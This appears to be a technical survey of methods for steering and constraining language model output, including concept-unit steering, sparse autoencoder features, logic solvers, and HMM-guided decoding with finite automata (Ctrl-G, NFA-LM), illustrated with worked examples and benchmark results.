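The software raises a concept by adding its learned vector to the hidden vectors of all masked positions, at every layer from a chosen one onward. This changes the concept unit's input rather than setting its activation directly. The strength is calibrated so that the largest effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. To raise several concepts at once, the software adds their vectors and rescales the sum to length one. At a fixed strength, each of four perpendicular vectors of equal length is therefore added at half the size it would have alone.

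Suppression reverses the sign and also subtracts the concept's effect from the logits. Plain subtraction has a side effect, because words that point away from the concept become more likely. For the concept "academic and commercial publishing", it promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive effects:

new logit = old logit − s · max(0, effect of the concept on the word).

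If the effect is 2 for "journal" and −1 for "problem", plain subtraction with s = 1.5 multiplies the weight of "journal" by 0.05 and that of "problem" by 4.5. The corrected version doesn't change the weight of "problem".

### Steering results and the cost in quality

Madsen and colleagues tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts, one at a time. A language model scored each 128-token text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

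| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse text. It also failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the lack of injected concepts in the model's training. They then trained it on 150 billion more tokens, including four short phases of training to respond to injections. In a smaller controlled experiment, adding these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left standard benchmarks almost unchanged.

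Even after this training, steering didn't beat the prompt, although the comparison favors steering because the prompt score comes from the earlier version of the model. Prompting is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants the model to bring up a topic. A score at one steering strength can also hide the trade-off between expressing the concept and maintaining text quality. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a more informative test that uses 100 simple concepts, 30 opening texts for each, and a range of strengths, so fluency can be compared at equal levels of control.

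The reduction in general ability is harder to measure. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size, none of them recent. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and used different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without concepts on the same data, and concluded that the reduction stays roughly constant as models grow. The smallest of these models are a poor guide, though, because the concept library makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling.

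### Concepts added after training

Pretraining Steerling took about three weeks on 320 processors. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) modified an existing model in a few hours on a single processor. They took the concept names from Wikipedia's category graph, which they used as an ontology (a hierarchy of concepts). A search starts at the top of the graph and moves down into subcategories that separate a sample of texts better than their parent does, until it has 100 concepts.

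The model encodes each concept's name or description as a vector of length one, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix M. For a hidden vector h, the layer computes

scores = M · h, and new hidden vector = M⁺ · scores,

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which converts scores back into a hidden vector. A short training phase adapts the later layers to the lost detail. Nothing bypasses the concepts at this layer, so a change to the scores affects everything that follows.

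Related concepts complicate such a change. Let the vectors for two concepts be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the hidden vector be (1, 1). The scores are 1 and 1.4. If a user sets the first score to 0 and keeps the second at 1.4, the hidden vector becomes (0, 1.75). Its second coordinate rises by 75%, which may make the vector unlike any that the later layers received in training.

The method preserved accuracy well. On AG News, for example, a classifier scored 91.8% using the modified model and 91.6% using the original. But the model was a small sentence encoder. Reducing its hidden vectors from 384 numbers to 100 kept enough information to sort texts into categories, which requires far less detail than writing text.

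### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged. Zhang describes it as a linear encoder that maps a hidden vector to a much longer list of features, and a linear decoder that reconstructs the vector from them. Training forces most features to be zero for any input, which encourages each active feature to have a distinct meaning. Someone must then identify that meaning. The software steers the model by adding the decoder's vector for a chosen feature to the hidden vector.

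The features often match recognizable concepts, and researchers have used them to steer sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning. Other models with sparse units behave similarly. *TopK Language Models* (2025) builds sparsity into the language model itself. Amplifying one hand-labeled unit made that model continue a story opening with much more text about work.

But a feature that detects a concept may be a poor way to produce it, and Zhang describes an evaluation that scores detection and production separately. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses a different signal for each. Madsen and colleagues, who developed a competing approach, cite experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random seeds found different features. A rule written for one autoencoder may therefore not work with another trained on the same model. In the same work,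 random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on standard tests, including tests that edit the model's behavior.

Abstract concepts may be especially hard for sparse autoencoders to capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues mathematically that enforcing sparsity suppresses variation in reasoning that is spread over many dimensions. Steering may also not require an autoencoder. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), changing 64 of the model's own neurons steered open-ended text about as well as recent methods that change the whole hidden vector.

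A program can also search over features instead of setting one by hand, as in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). Bing and Shao's failed searches are a reason to check that the feature values it finds resemble those that real text produces.

### Writing rules over the units

The simplest rule sets one unit to a fixed value, such as "sports = 100". This guarantees the unit's value but only makes the corresponding text more likely. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, 5% to 24% of texts still belonged to the wrong category.

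Software can exclude a set of concepts by setting their units to zero or suppressing each one. In one of Sun and colleagues' review classifiers, removing the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. Another model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price, so most of the changes affected the intended reviews. Excluding a topic from generated text is harder because the unnamed units can still supply it. Adding up Steerling's penalties for several related concepts may also penalize a word such as "dose" once for each concept, even in a harmless sentence.

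An answer can satisfy an implication such as "if medical advice, then express uncertainty" either by expressing uncertainty or by containing no medical advice, so an optimizer may drop the advice instead of adding the intended uncertainty. Suppose the medical unit is at m = 0.9, the uncertainty unit is at u = 0.2, and the optimizer minimizes the penalty m(1 − u), which is 0.72. Raising u to 0.9 lowers the penalty to 0.09, but lowering m to 0.1 instead lowers it slightly further, to 0.08.

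A developer can avoid this by treating the medical unit only as a trigger:

1. Read the medical unit on the user's question and again after each block of the answer.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, raise the uncertainty unit for the next block.
3. Check the finished answer with a separate classifier and try again if it fails.

Reading the question first matters, because otherwise the model may give the advice before the rule takes effect.

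The closest tested example is a chatbot by Sun and colleagues with four named units, for harmless questions, harmful questions, harmless answers and toxic answers. A rule could activate the harmless-answer unit whenever the harmful-question unit is on. Sun and colleagues measured detection and steering separately. The chatbot recognized toxic questions with 99.96% accuracy, and its answers followed the chosen setting 91.4% of the time, so most failures of such a rule would probably come from steering.

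### Applying logic to many units at once

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) connects sparse autoencoder features to a logic solver. The system represents each concept by one feature, a weighted group of features, or a small decision tree that can require some features and exclude others. As the model processes text, the system compares each concept's score with a threshold and passes the result to the solver as true or false. The solver applies rules written with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" until it can derive nothing new. The system then steers the model toward the conclusion.

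One problem in PrOntoQA, a test of deduction with invented words, has 24 such rules. To decide whether Alex is not fast, the solver follows this chain:

Alex → lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast.

The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column is for the instruction-tuned version, using the majority answer from four attempts with written-out reasoning.

| Task | Base model | Written reasoning and vote | Features and solver |
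|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Match train colors to a flag | 41.0% | 91.3% | 74.7% |
| Same, with colors given as similes | 29.7% | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| ProverQA, hard logic problems | 36.8% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The solver makes long deductions reliable. However, Helff and colleagues gave it the rules as formulas, so the language model didn't have to extract them from the text. The instruction-tuned model stayed near 50% on PrOntoQA even with the same formulas in its prompt, which suggests that the gain comes from the solver. The invented words appear verbatim in the question, so simple string matching might also have found them.

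The similes, which replace "red" with phrases such as "like a tomato", are better evidence for using latent features. A plain autoencoder feature recognized none of them, while groups of features recognized 93% in Llama. Results varied by phrase. With the model Gemma 2 9B, the system recognized "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time.

The flag task also shows a limit of simple rules. The printed formula for France is "blue and white and red", and the one for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". In ordinary logic these are the same condition, so the system needs the positions of the colors as well.

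When steering toward the answer, accuracy depended heavily on the settings. On one-step PrOntoQA problems with Gemma, it was 33% at a strength of 0.2, 94% at 0.4 and 34% at 0.6. It also fell from 94% to 59% with five features per concept instead of seven. Helff and colleagues chose the features for "true" and "false" by hand. They call performance stable across a broad range of settings, although they acknowledge that it is most sensitive to steering strength.

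They also tested safety rules, such as "if terrorism, then unsafe", over 14 categories. A baseline that used the autoencoder alone reached 57.9% accuracy, averaged equally over safe and unsafe texts. Their system reached 73.4% with one feature per concept and 83.0% with decision trees. This test measured only detection. If a detector caught 83% of unsafe texts and cleared 83% of safe ones, and 5% of all texts were unsafe, only about one alarm in five would be correct. A medical rule built on a detector like this would add warnings to many answers that don't need them.

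Helff and colleagues show that logic can combine many concept units, but their system steers toward a single answer, such as "true" or the name of a country. The evidence for steering open-ended text covers mainly one concept at a time. Their solver treats each concept as either true or false, and they suggest using probabilistic logic to handle uncertainty. Probabilistic logic would still describe only the text already read or written, and guaranteeing that the finished text satisfies a rule requires knowing which next words still leave a way to satisfy it.

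## Guaranteeing a rule with a hidden Markov model and an automaton

A language model can't efficiently compute the probability that its finished text will meet a rule. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can, provided that a finite automaton expresses the rule. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this fact to make GPT-2 include given keywords, in a system called GeLaTo. Its 2024 successor, Ctrl-G, works with any rule written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). The procedure has five steps:

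1. Sample a large number of texts from the language model.
2. Fit an HMM to these texts.
3. Write the rule as a DFA.
4. Working backward from the end of the text, compute the probability that the DFA will accept, starting from every pair of an HMM state and a DFA state.
5. During generation, multiply the language model's probability for each candidate token by the probability that the text will meet the rule if that token comes next.

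A developer carries out the first two steps once for each language model. A new rule requires a new DFA and a new backward computation, but no training.

### Fitting the HMM

An HMM consists of three tables, which hold the probabilities of starting in each state, moving from each state to each other state, and emitting each token from each state.

Training maximizes the average log probability that the HMM gives to the language model's texts. This also minimizes the divergence between the two models, which is

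KL(p_LM ‖ p_HMM) = average of log p_LM(x) − average of log p_HMM(x),

with both averages taken over texts from the language model. The first average doesn't depend on the HMM, so raising the second lowers the divergence. The standard training algorithm, expectation–maximization, alternates between estimating which states produced each text and updating the tables to fit those estimates.

GeLaTo used an HMM with 4,096 hidden states, and Ctrl-G used one with 32,768. For TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, Zhang and colleagues fitted the HMM to 5 million samples. This HMM has about 2 billion parameters, roughly half of them in the transition table, which has 32,768², or about 1.07 billion, entries. The hidden states have no names because the rule refers only to tokens.

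Fitting an HMM can take fairly little compute. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report that drawing 2 million samples from Llama 3.1 8B took about two hours on one H100 processor. Training an HMM with a compressed transition table then took from 0.2 hours for 1,024 states to 3 hours for 16,384 states.

This kind of HMM models texts of a fixed length n. The software pads shorter texts with an end-of-text token, and once that token appears, every later token must be the same.

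### Writing the rule as a DFA

If "Clare" and "Hall" are single tokens, a DFA for "the text must contain Clare Hall" needs three states. The table shows which state each token leads to.

| Current state | "Clare" | "Hall" | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Halfway | Start | Start |
| Halfway | Halfway | Done | Start |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done |

The DFA stays in Start for the first three words of "Clowns is near Clare Hall", then moves to Halfway at "Clare" and to Done at "Hall", so it accepts the text. Because of the second row, it also accepts "Clare Clare Hall". The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a standard method for finding strings, builds such a DFA for any phrase, and the DFA's size is proportional to the phrase's length. When several forms of a word are acceptable, such as "snow", "snowing" and "snowy", the related Aho–Corasick algorithm builds one DFA for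 all of them.

The developer has to write the rule in terms of tokens, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits words such as "frisbee" into several tokens ("fr", "is" and "bee"). GeLaTo also requires a space, a comma or the end of the text after each keyword, so that "car" doesn't match the beginning of "carpet".

Larger rules are combinations of smaller ones:

| Combination | Construction |
|---|---|
| Both rules | Run both DFAs at once and accept if both accept |
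| Either rule | Run both DFAs at once and accept if at least one accepts |
| Not this rule | Swap the accepting and non-accepting states |
| One phrase, then another | Merge the first DFA's accepting state with the second's start state |

For arbitrary DFAs, the last combination can require exponentially many states. Zhang and colleagues observed that phrase-matching DFAs avoid this problem because the first DFA has nothing left to check once its phrase has appeared.

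The published code, *Ctrl-G* by joshuacnf, includes a tutorial that combines several rules. The text must begin with "on a fine sunny" and end with "in the park". In between, the model has to write 7 to 12 words that mention a child and then a cat or dog. *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) lists other possible rules, including banned phrases, a restricted vocabulary and an exact number of sentences or paragraphs.

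Because the length is limited, every rule on the tokens has a DFA, but it may be far too large to build. Running two DFAs at once can multiply their numbers of states. A rule that requires five single-token keywords in any order needs 2⁵ = 32 states, and a rule that requires nine needs 512.

### Computing the probability of acceptance

Let aₜ(z, s) be the probability that the DFA will end in an accepting state, given that the HMM is in state z at position t and that the DFA is in state s after reading t tokens. At the last position no tokens remain, so

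aₙ(z, s) = 1 if s is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

At an earlier position, the result depends on the next hidden state z′ and the next token x. The law of total probability gives

aₜ(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) · p(x | z′) · aₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, x)), summed over all z′ and x,

where δ(s, x) is the state that the DFA enters from s after reading x. The formula relies on one property of each machine. Once the HMM's current state is known, the earlier text provides no further information about what the HMM will emit next. And once the DFA's current state and the next token are known, its next state is certain. The pair (z, s) therefore summarizes everything about the past that matters.

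Many tokens have the same effect on the DFA. From the Start state above, every token except "Clare" leads back to Start. The software can therefore add up their probabilities in advance. Let E(z′, s, s′) be the total probability that z′ emits a token that moves the DFA from s to s′. Then

aₜ(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) · E(z′, s, s′) · aₜ₊₁(z′, s′), summed over all z′ and s′.

The values of E are the same at every position, so the software computes them only once. This takes about mhV steps, where h is the number of hidden states, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and m is the number of edges in the DFA (pairs of states that at least one token connects). At each of the n positions, the software then goes through every edge once for each pair of hidden states, which takes nmh² steps in total. This second number of steps is larger than the first as long as V is smaller than nh, so Zhang and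 colleagues give the overall running time as O(nmh²).

The "Clare Hall" DFA has six edges, so for a text of 32 tokens and an HMM with 32,768 states, the backward computation takes about 2 × 10¹¹ steps. A modern graphics processor can handle this easily.

During generation, the software also updates the probability of each hidden state after every token. The probability of meeting the rule α is then

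p_HMM(α | text so far) = Σ p(z | text so far) · aₜ(z, s), summed over all z,

where s is the DFA's current state. For step 5, the software computes this probability for each candidate token as if the token had already been added.

### A three-token example

Suppose that the text has three tokens, it must contain a certain keyword, and the first token was something else. The HMM has two states:

| State | Probability at the start | Emits the keyword | Next state is A | Next state is B |
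|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The backward computation starts with the last token. If the HMM is in state A at position 2 and the keyword is still missing, the probability that the third token is the keyword is 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.25. From state B, it is 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.40.

The software also needs to know how likely each state is. State A emits something other than the keyword with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.4, so the first token makes A more likely. If the second token isn't the keyword either, the probabilities change as follows:

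| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first token | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| After moving to position 2 | 0.608 | 0.392 |
| After a second token that isn't the keyword | 0.777 | 0.223 |

The probability of still meeting the rule is then 0.777 · 0.25 + 0.223 · 0.40 = 0.283. If the second token is the keyword, this probability is 1.

Now suppose the language model gives the keyword a probability of 0.05 at the second position. The keyword's weight is 0.05 · 1 = 0.05, and the other tokens' combined weight is 0.95 · 0.283 = 0.269. Rescaling raises the keyword's probability to 0.05/0.319, or about 0.157. Masking would have left it at 0.05, because the keyword could still come third.

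The example treats all other tokens alike, but in a real vocabulary they affect the estimate differently. If only state B emits a word, the HMM must be in state B when that word appears, and the chance of acceptance is 0.40. If only state A emits it, the chance is 0.25. Guidance therefore favors the first word by a factor of 1.6, so the method can choose words that lead up to the keyword.

### Why every output meets the rule

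If the second token isn't the keyword, the DFA can accept only if the third token is. Every other third token has an acceptance probability of zero, so its weight is zero no matter what probability the language model assigns it. This would still be true if the HMM had estimated the chance of acceptance as 0.9 or 0.001 instead of 0.283. The guarantee depends only on which probabilities are zero, and the DFA determines this exactly at the last position.

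The guarantee applies only to outputs that the system finishes. At least one text of the allowed length must meet the rule, and the two models must give some valid token a probability above zero at every step. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) assume a similar condition for their extension of Ctrl-G. The condition could fail if, for instance, the software keeps only the language model's 50 most likely tokens before it applies the guidance, and none of them can lead to a valid text. The system would then have no token to choose, so it would produce no output instead of an invalid one.

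The guarantee doesn't require an HMM, so adding one is useful only if it improves what the language model writes. Dang and colleagues ran the backward computation with yes-or-no values that record only whether the DFA can still accept within the remaining tokens. Ordinary masking instead checks whether a valid ending of any length exists. When Llama 3.1 8B had 128 tokens to write a function call in JSON, ordinary masking produced valid output 95.3% of the time, because some texts reached the limit before they were complete. Dang and colleagues' method always produced valid output and was only 10% slower than unconstrained generation.

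### Why quality depends on the HMM

In the three-token example, suppose that the language model would also give the keyword a probability of 0.05 at the third position. The correct probability of choosing it at the second position is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05) = 0.513.

Guidance gave only 0.157. The HMM estimated the chance of a keyword at the third position as 0.283, when it was actually 0.05, so it underestimated the risk of leaving the keyword until later. As a result, guidance forced the keyword into the last position in 84% of texts, compared with 95% under masking and 49% in the correct distribution. A more accurate HMM would have fixed this without changing the rule or the language model.

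Zhang, Dang and colleagues tested this connection in GeLaTo by generating text with HMMs saved at different stages of training. As the HMM fitted GPT-2's samples better, the BLEU score of the generated sentences rose. However, there is no known limit on how far the guided text can differ from the correct distribution. Sun and Meel prove bounds for their approximation of the HMM's probabilities, but note that these don't cover the difference between the HMM and the language model.

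The method also assumes that the rule and the fluency of the text are independent, given the words so far. This is reasonable if the language model doesn't know the rule. But if the keywords are already in the prompt and the model has learned to use them, multiplying by the HMM's estimate counts the same information twice. For this case, Zhang and colleagues replaced the product with a weighted compromise between the two models:

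p(next token) ∝ p_HMM(next token | text so far, α)ʷ · p_LM(next token | text so far)¹⁻ʷ.

They chose w = 0.3, but results on their main benchmark were strong for any value between 0.1 and 0.8.

A poor HMM can make the output worse than masking would. Dang and colleagues used the same kind of compromise to guide Llama 3.1 8B in writing database queries, and corrected the results with sequential Monte Carlo. The table shows the share of queries that returned the right answer.

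| Method | 1 sample | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking with a deadline | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM guidance | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one sample, which allows no correction, HMM guidance did worst. With eight particles, it did no better than the simpler mask with a deadline. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, since the test had only 500 questions. Still, for a strict format such as a query language, these results give a developer little reason to fit an HMM. The HMM had only 1,024 states, and the rule was a nondeterministic automaton, for which this version of the guidance is less exact.

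The correction also makes the size of the HMM less important. On function calls with 16 particles, accuracy was 71.5% for an HMM with 1,024 states and 71.6% for one with 16,384. Ordinary masking reached 69.7%.

### Results on keywords and missing text

Zhang and colleagues tested GeLaTo and Ctrl-G on CommonGen, with three to five concepts per sentence. All systems in the table used GPT-2 Large. NeuroLogic A*esque is a version of NeuroLogic Decoding that estimates how each partial sentence will continue.

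| Method | Model trained with keywords | BLEU, test | All concepts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Yes | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| NeuroLogic A*esque | Yes | 28.2 | 98.8% |
| GeLaTo | Yes | 34.1 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | Yes | 34.4 | 100% |
| NeuroLogic A*esque | No | 28.6 | not reported |
| GeLaTo | No | 29.0 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | No | 31.5 | 100% |

The 100% figures follow from the method, so the BLEU scores are more informative. They show that guaranteeing the constraint didn't make the output less similar to human sentences. Human raters saw smaller differences. On a scale from 1 to 3, they gave GeLaTo an overall score of 2.60 and gave 2.54 to NADO, which trains a neural network to predict whether the text will meet the constraint. NADO scored slightly higher for plausibility and for how well its sentences were formed.

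Zhang and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G with six to nine concepts. It still included all of them every time, and its BLEU scores stayed well above those of FUDGE and NeuroLogic A*esque.

The same method can fill gaps in a story, because the text around the gaps is a list of phrases that must appear in order. Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G, using a GPT-2 Small never trained to fill gaps, with a GPT-2 Small trained for the task. With 13% of the characters missing, their BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 85.4 for Ctrl-G and 85.2 for the trained model. With 40% missing, Ctrl-G scored 57.2 and the trained model 53.8. The trained model may have scored lower because it was trained mostly on stories with about 15% missing. All these scores are high partly because they include the text that was already given.

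### Results on text editing

The largest test of Ctrl-G used TULU2-7B to suggest passages for stories. The system had to continue a story in half of the 800 test cases and insert a passage between two given parts in the other half. Some cases had no constraint, while others required one to three phrases, a word count within a given range, or both.

For insertions, Zhang and colleagues gave TULU2 only the text before the gap. They made the text after the gap part of the rule, so only the HMM could steer the passage toward that text.

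For each case, Ctrl-G generated 128 passages and kept the one to which TULU2 itself gave the highest probability. This reranking can remove passages in which a required phrase appears awkwardly. The published scores therefore measure the combined effect of guidance and reranking, and there are none for a single passage generated without reranking.

Three people rated each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. A passage counted as satisfactory overall if it met the constraints and its average rating was above 3.

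| Task | System | Average rating | Met the constraints | Satisfactory overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | TULU2 with a prompt | 3.83 | 23% | 21% |
| Continuation | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion | TULU2 with a prompt | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| Insertion | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G if one ignores the constraints. Almost all of its continuations that met the constraints were rated above 3, so its low overall score comes from violating them. Ctrl-G never violated a constraint, but 8% of its continuations and 21% of its insertions were not good enough.

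Constraints did little harm to Ctrl-G's writing. Its average rating for insertions fell from 3.77 with no constraints to 3.59 with both kinds of constraint, while GPT-4's fell from 3.79 to 3.10. For continuations, both systems lost about 0.2 points. The raters agreed only moderately, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues also drew 128 samples from each competing system, but they kept the most probable sample without checking whether it met the constraints. A simple program can check for phrases and count words, so a developer would normally keep a sample that passed. Doing so here would probably have raised GPT-4's success rate considerably. GPT-4 is also old now. The experiment is evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can meet such rules every time and still write acceptable text, but it is weaker evidence that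 large models need this method.

### A rule for arithmetic problems

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve reasoning with a rule about words. They gave TULU2-7B 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and asked it to write out its reasoning. In 293 cases, the model left out at least one of the numbers in the problem. It solved 14.6% of these, compared with 34.6% of the full set. They then used Ctrl-G on these 293 problems to require that every number appear in the reasoning.

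In Van den Broeck's example, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and someone buys 16. Without the rule, the model never used the $5 and answered $24. With the rule, it correctly calculated that a pair of glasses costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64.

With majority voting over 16 attempts, the model solved 28.3% of the 293 problems with the rule, 3.4 percentage points (about ten problems) more than without it. Majority voting alone seems to have helped more, raising accuracy from 14.6% to about 25%. Zhang and colleagues present the trial only as a proof of concept, and a gain this small could be partly luck. The rule also can't make the model use a number correctly, because a DFA that checks for "16" accepts it in any calculation.

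### Running time and the size of the rule

HMM guidance is much slower than masking. In tests by Dang and colleagues, it multiplied the time per token by 3.1 with 1,024 hidden states and by 10.2 with 16,384. Ordinary masking increased the time by only 8%.

Ctrl-G is still far faster than earlier methods that plan ahead. The table gives the seconds each method takes to generate one CommonGen sentence when the language model has not been trained with keywords.

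| Method | 3 concepts | 4 concepts | 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic A*esque | 472.9 | 542.5 | 613.9 |
| GeLaTo, 4,096 states | 69.8 | 97.9 | 143.0 |
| Ctrl-G, 4,096 states | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Ctrl-G, 32,768 states | 4.1 | 9.0 | 22.3 |

GeLaTo processes the keyword rule step by step on a CPU, while Ctrl-G represents the DFA as a matrix and runs the whole computation on a GPU. With the larger HMM, each additional concept slightly more than doubled Ctrl-G's time, which is consistent with each concept at least doubling the number of DFA states. For a fixed DFA, the time Ctrl-G adds per token does not grow as the text gets longer.

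The main practical limit is therefore the size of the DFA, and even a short rule can require a huge DFA. For the rule "the 20th token from the end must be a keyword", the DFA has to record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, because any of them could be the 20th from the end once the text is finished. This takes about 2²⁰ states, or roughly a million.

Sun and Meel tested Ctrl-G on 500 rules chosen to be difficult for DFAs, using small HMMs with 128 states. It finished 45% of them with the language model Qwen3.5-2B and 43% with Gemma 4 E2B. On the rest, it ran out of memory or exceeded the 256-second limit. A nondeterministic automaton can express each rule with at most 50 states, but Ctrl-G's recurrence requires a deterministic one.

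## Larger rules, nested grammars and control of meaning

Ctrl-G needs a rule that fits into a deterministic automaton of manageable size and an HMM that approximates the language model well. Work from 2025 and 2026 loosens these requirements with more compact automata and support for nested grammars and attributes such as toxicity. It also tries to bring the HMM closer to the language model.

### Why nondeterministic automata can be smaller

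A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several possible moves for the same token, and it accepts a text if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. The earlier rule that the 20th token from the end must be a keyword requires about a million states in a DFA but only 21 in an NFA. The NFA needs fewer because, when it reads a keyword, it can either stay in the start state or begin counting the 19 tokens that must follow.

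The rule "some keyword on the list occurs exactly once" behaves similarly. An NFA can pick one keyword at the start and track only that one, which takes a few states per keyword. A DFA must track whether each keyword has occurred zero times, once or more than once. For 20 keywords, that takes 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) states.

The difference also matters for formats that developers use. Dang and colleagues wrote a grammar for database queries as an NFA that reads single characters. It had 7,999 states, while the equivalent DFA had 57,263. The NFA for whole tokens had 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory before it could build the DFA.

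### Counting each text once

Ctrl-G's backward computation adds up probabilities over paths through the automaton. In a DFA every text has one path. An NFA can have several accepting paths for the same text, and Dang and colleagues prove that the computation then weights each text by its number of accepting paths. Under the "exactly once" rule, a sentence that uses three listed keywords once each gets three times the weight of an equally probable sentence with only one such keyword.

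Removing this bias exactly is #P-complete, even if all texts are equally likely. Sun and Meel therefore estimate the acceptance probability by sampling, in a system called NFA-LM. Their method uses the fact that software can quickly check whether one particular ending is valid from a given state, although it can't quickly count all valid endings. It works as follows:

1. Put the NFA's states in a fixed order.
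2. Start at the end of the text and work backward. For every pair of an NFA state and an HMM state, store random samples of valid endings, each included with a probability proportional to its probability under the HMM.
3. To build the samples for the previous position, place each possible token in front of the endings stored for the states it leads to. Thin the samples so that all of them have the same sampling rate.
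4. If an ending is valid from several of those states, keep only the copies that came from the first one in the order.
5. Count the remaining endings and divide by the sampling rate.

Suppose a token leads to state 1 or state 2. Endings A and B are valid from state 1, and B and C from state 2. The HMM gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Adding the totals for the two states gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which counts B twice. Now suppose the software draws 1,000 samples. From each state, a sample includes each valid ending with a probability equal to its HMM probability. Step 4 discards about 100 copies of B that came from state 2. About 600 endings remain, so the estimate is about 0.6, the correct total.

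NFA-LM also groups its samples, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so a few unlucky samples have little effect. During generation, it combines the stored samples for all states the NFA could have reached, again counting each ending once.

### What the error bound covers

Sun and Meel prove that, for any given text, the estimates at all positions are within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact probabilities, with at most a δ chance of failure. They set both to 0.1. For 232 of their 500 test rules, they could compute the exact values by brute force with the HMM for Gemma 4 E2B, and the largest relative error was 0.3%.

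They also bound the effect on the distribution of whole texts. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For texts of n tokens, it is at most nε. With 64 tokens and ε = 0.1, the bound is 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.0016. The bound on running time grows with 1/ε², so it would rise by a factor of 4,096. The small measured errors suggest that the actual distance is far below the theorem's bound.

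The time bound also grows with the cube of the number of NFA states and the square of the number of HMM states. The tests used 128 HMM states. Using 32,768, as in Ctrl-G's largest HMM, would multiply the bound by about 65,000, and nobody has shown that NFA-LM is practical at that size.

### The test on 500 difficult rules

Sun and Meel drew their 500 rules from ten families, such as "some keyword occurs an odd number of times" and "some keyword appears on both sides of a given word". Each rule used up to 20 keywords from CommonGen. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, graded the quality of the text from 1 to 4.

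| Method | Language model | Rules satisfied | Average time | Quality of successful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Prompt | Qwen3.5-2B | 38.0% | 1.0 s | 1.89 |
| Prompt | Gemma 4 E2B | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 2.8 s | 1.75 |
| XGrammar | Gemma 4 E2B | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 152.6 s | 2.58 |
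| Ctrl-G | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 27.7 s | 2.44 |
| NFA-LM | Gemma 4 E2B | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

NFA-LM and the masking tool XGrammar both satisfied every rule, so their quality scores cover the same 500 cases. NFA-LM scored clearly higher, by 0.64 points with Gemma and 0.69 with Qwen. One example required a keyword on both sides of "and". XGrammar finished a sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated "end" 46 times, and added the missing words just before the length limit. NFA-LM continued the sentence with "and uses the style in the film".

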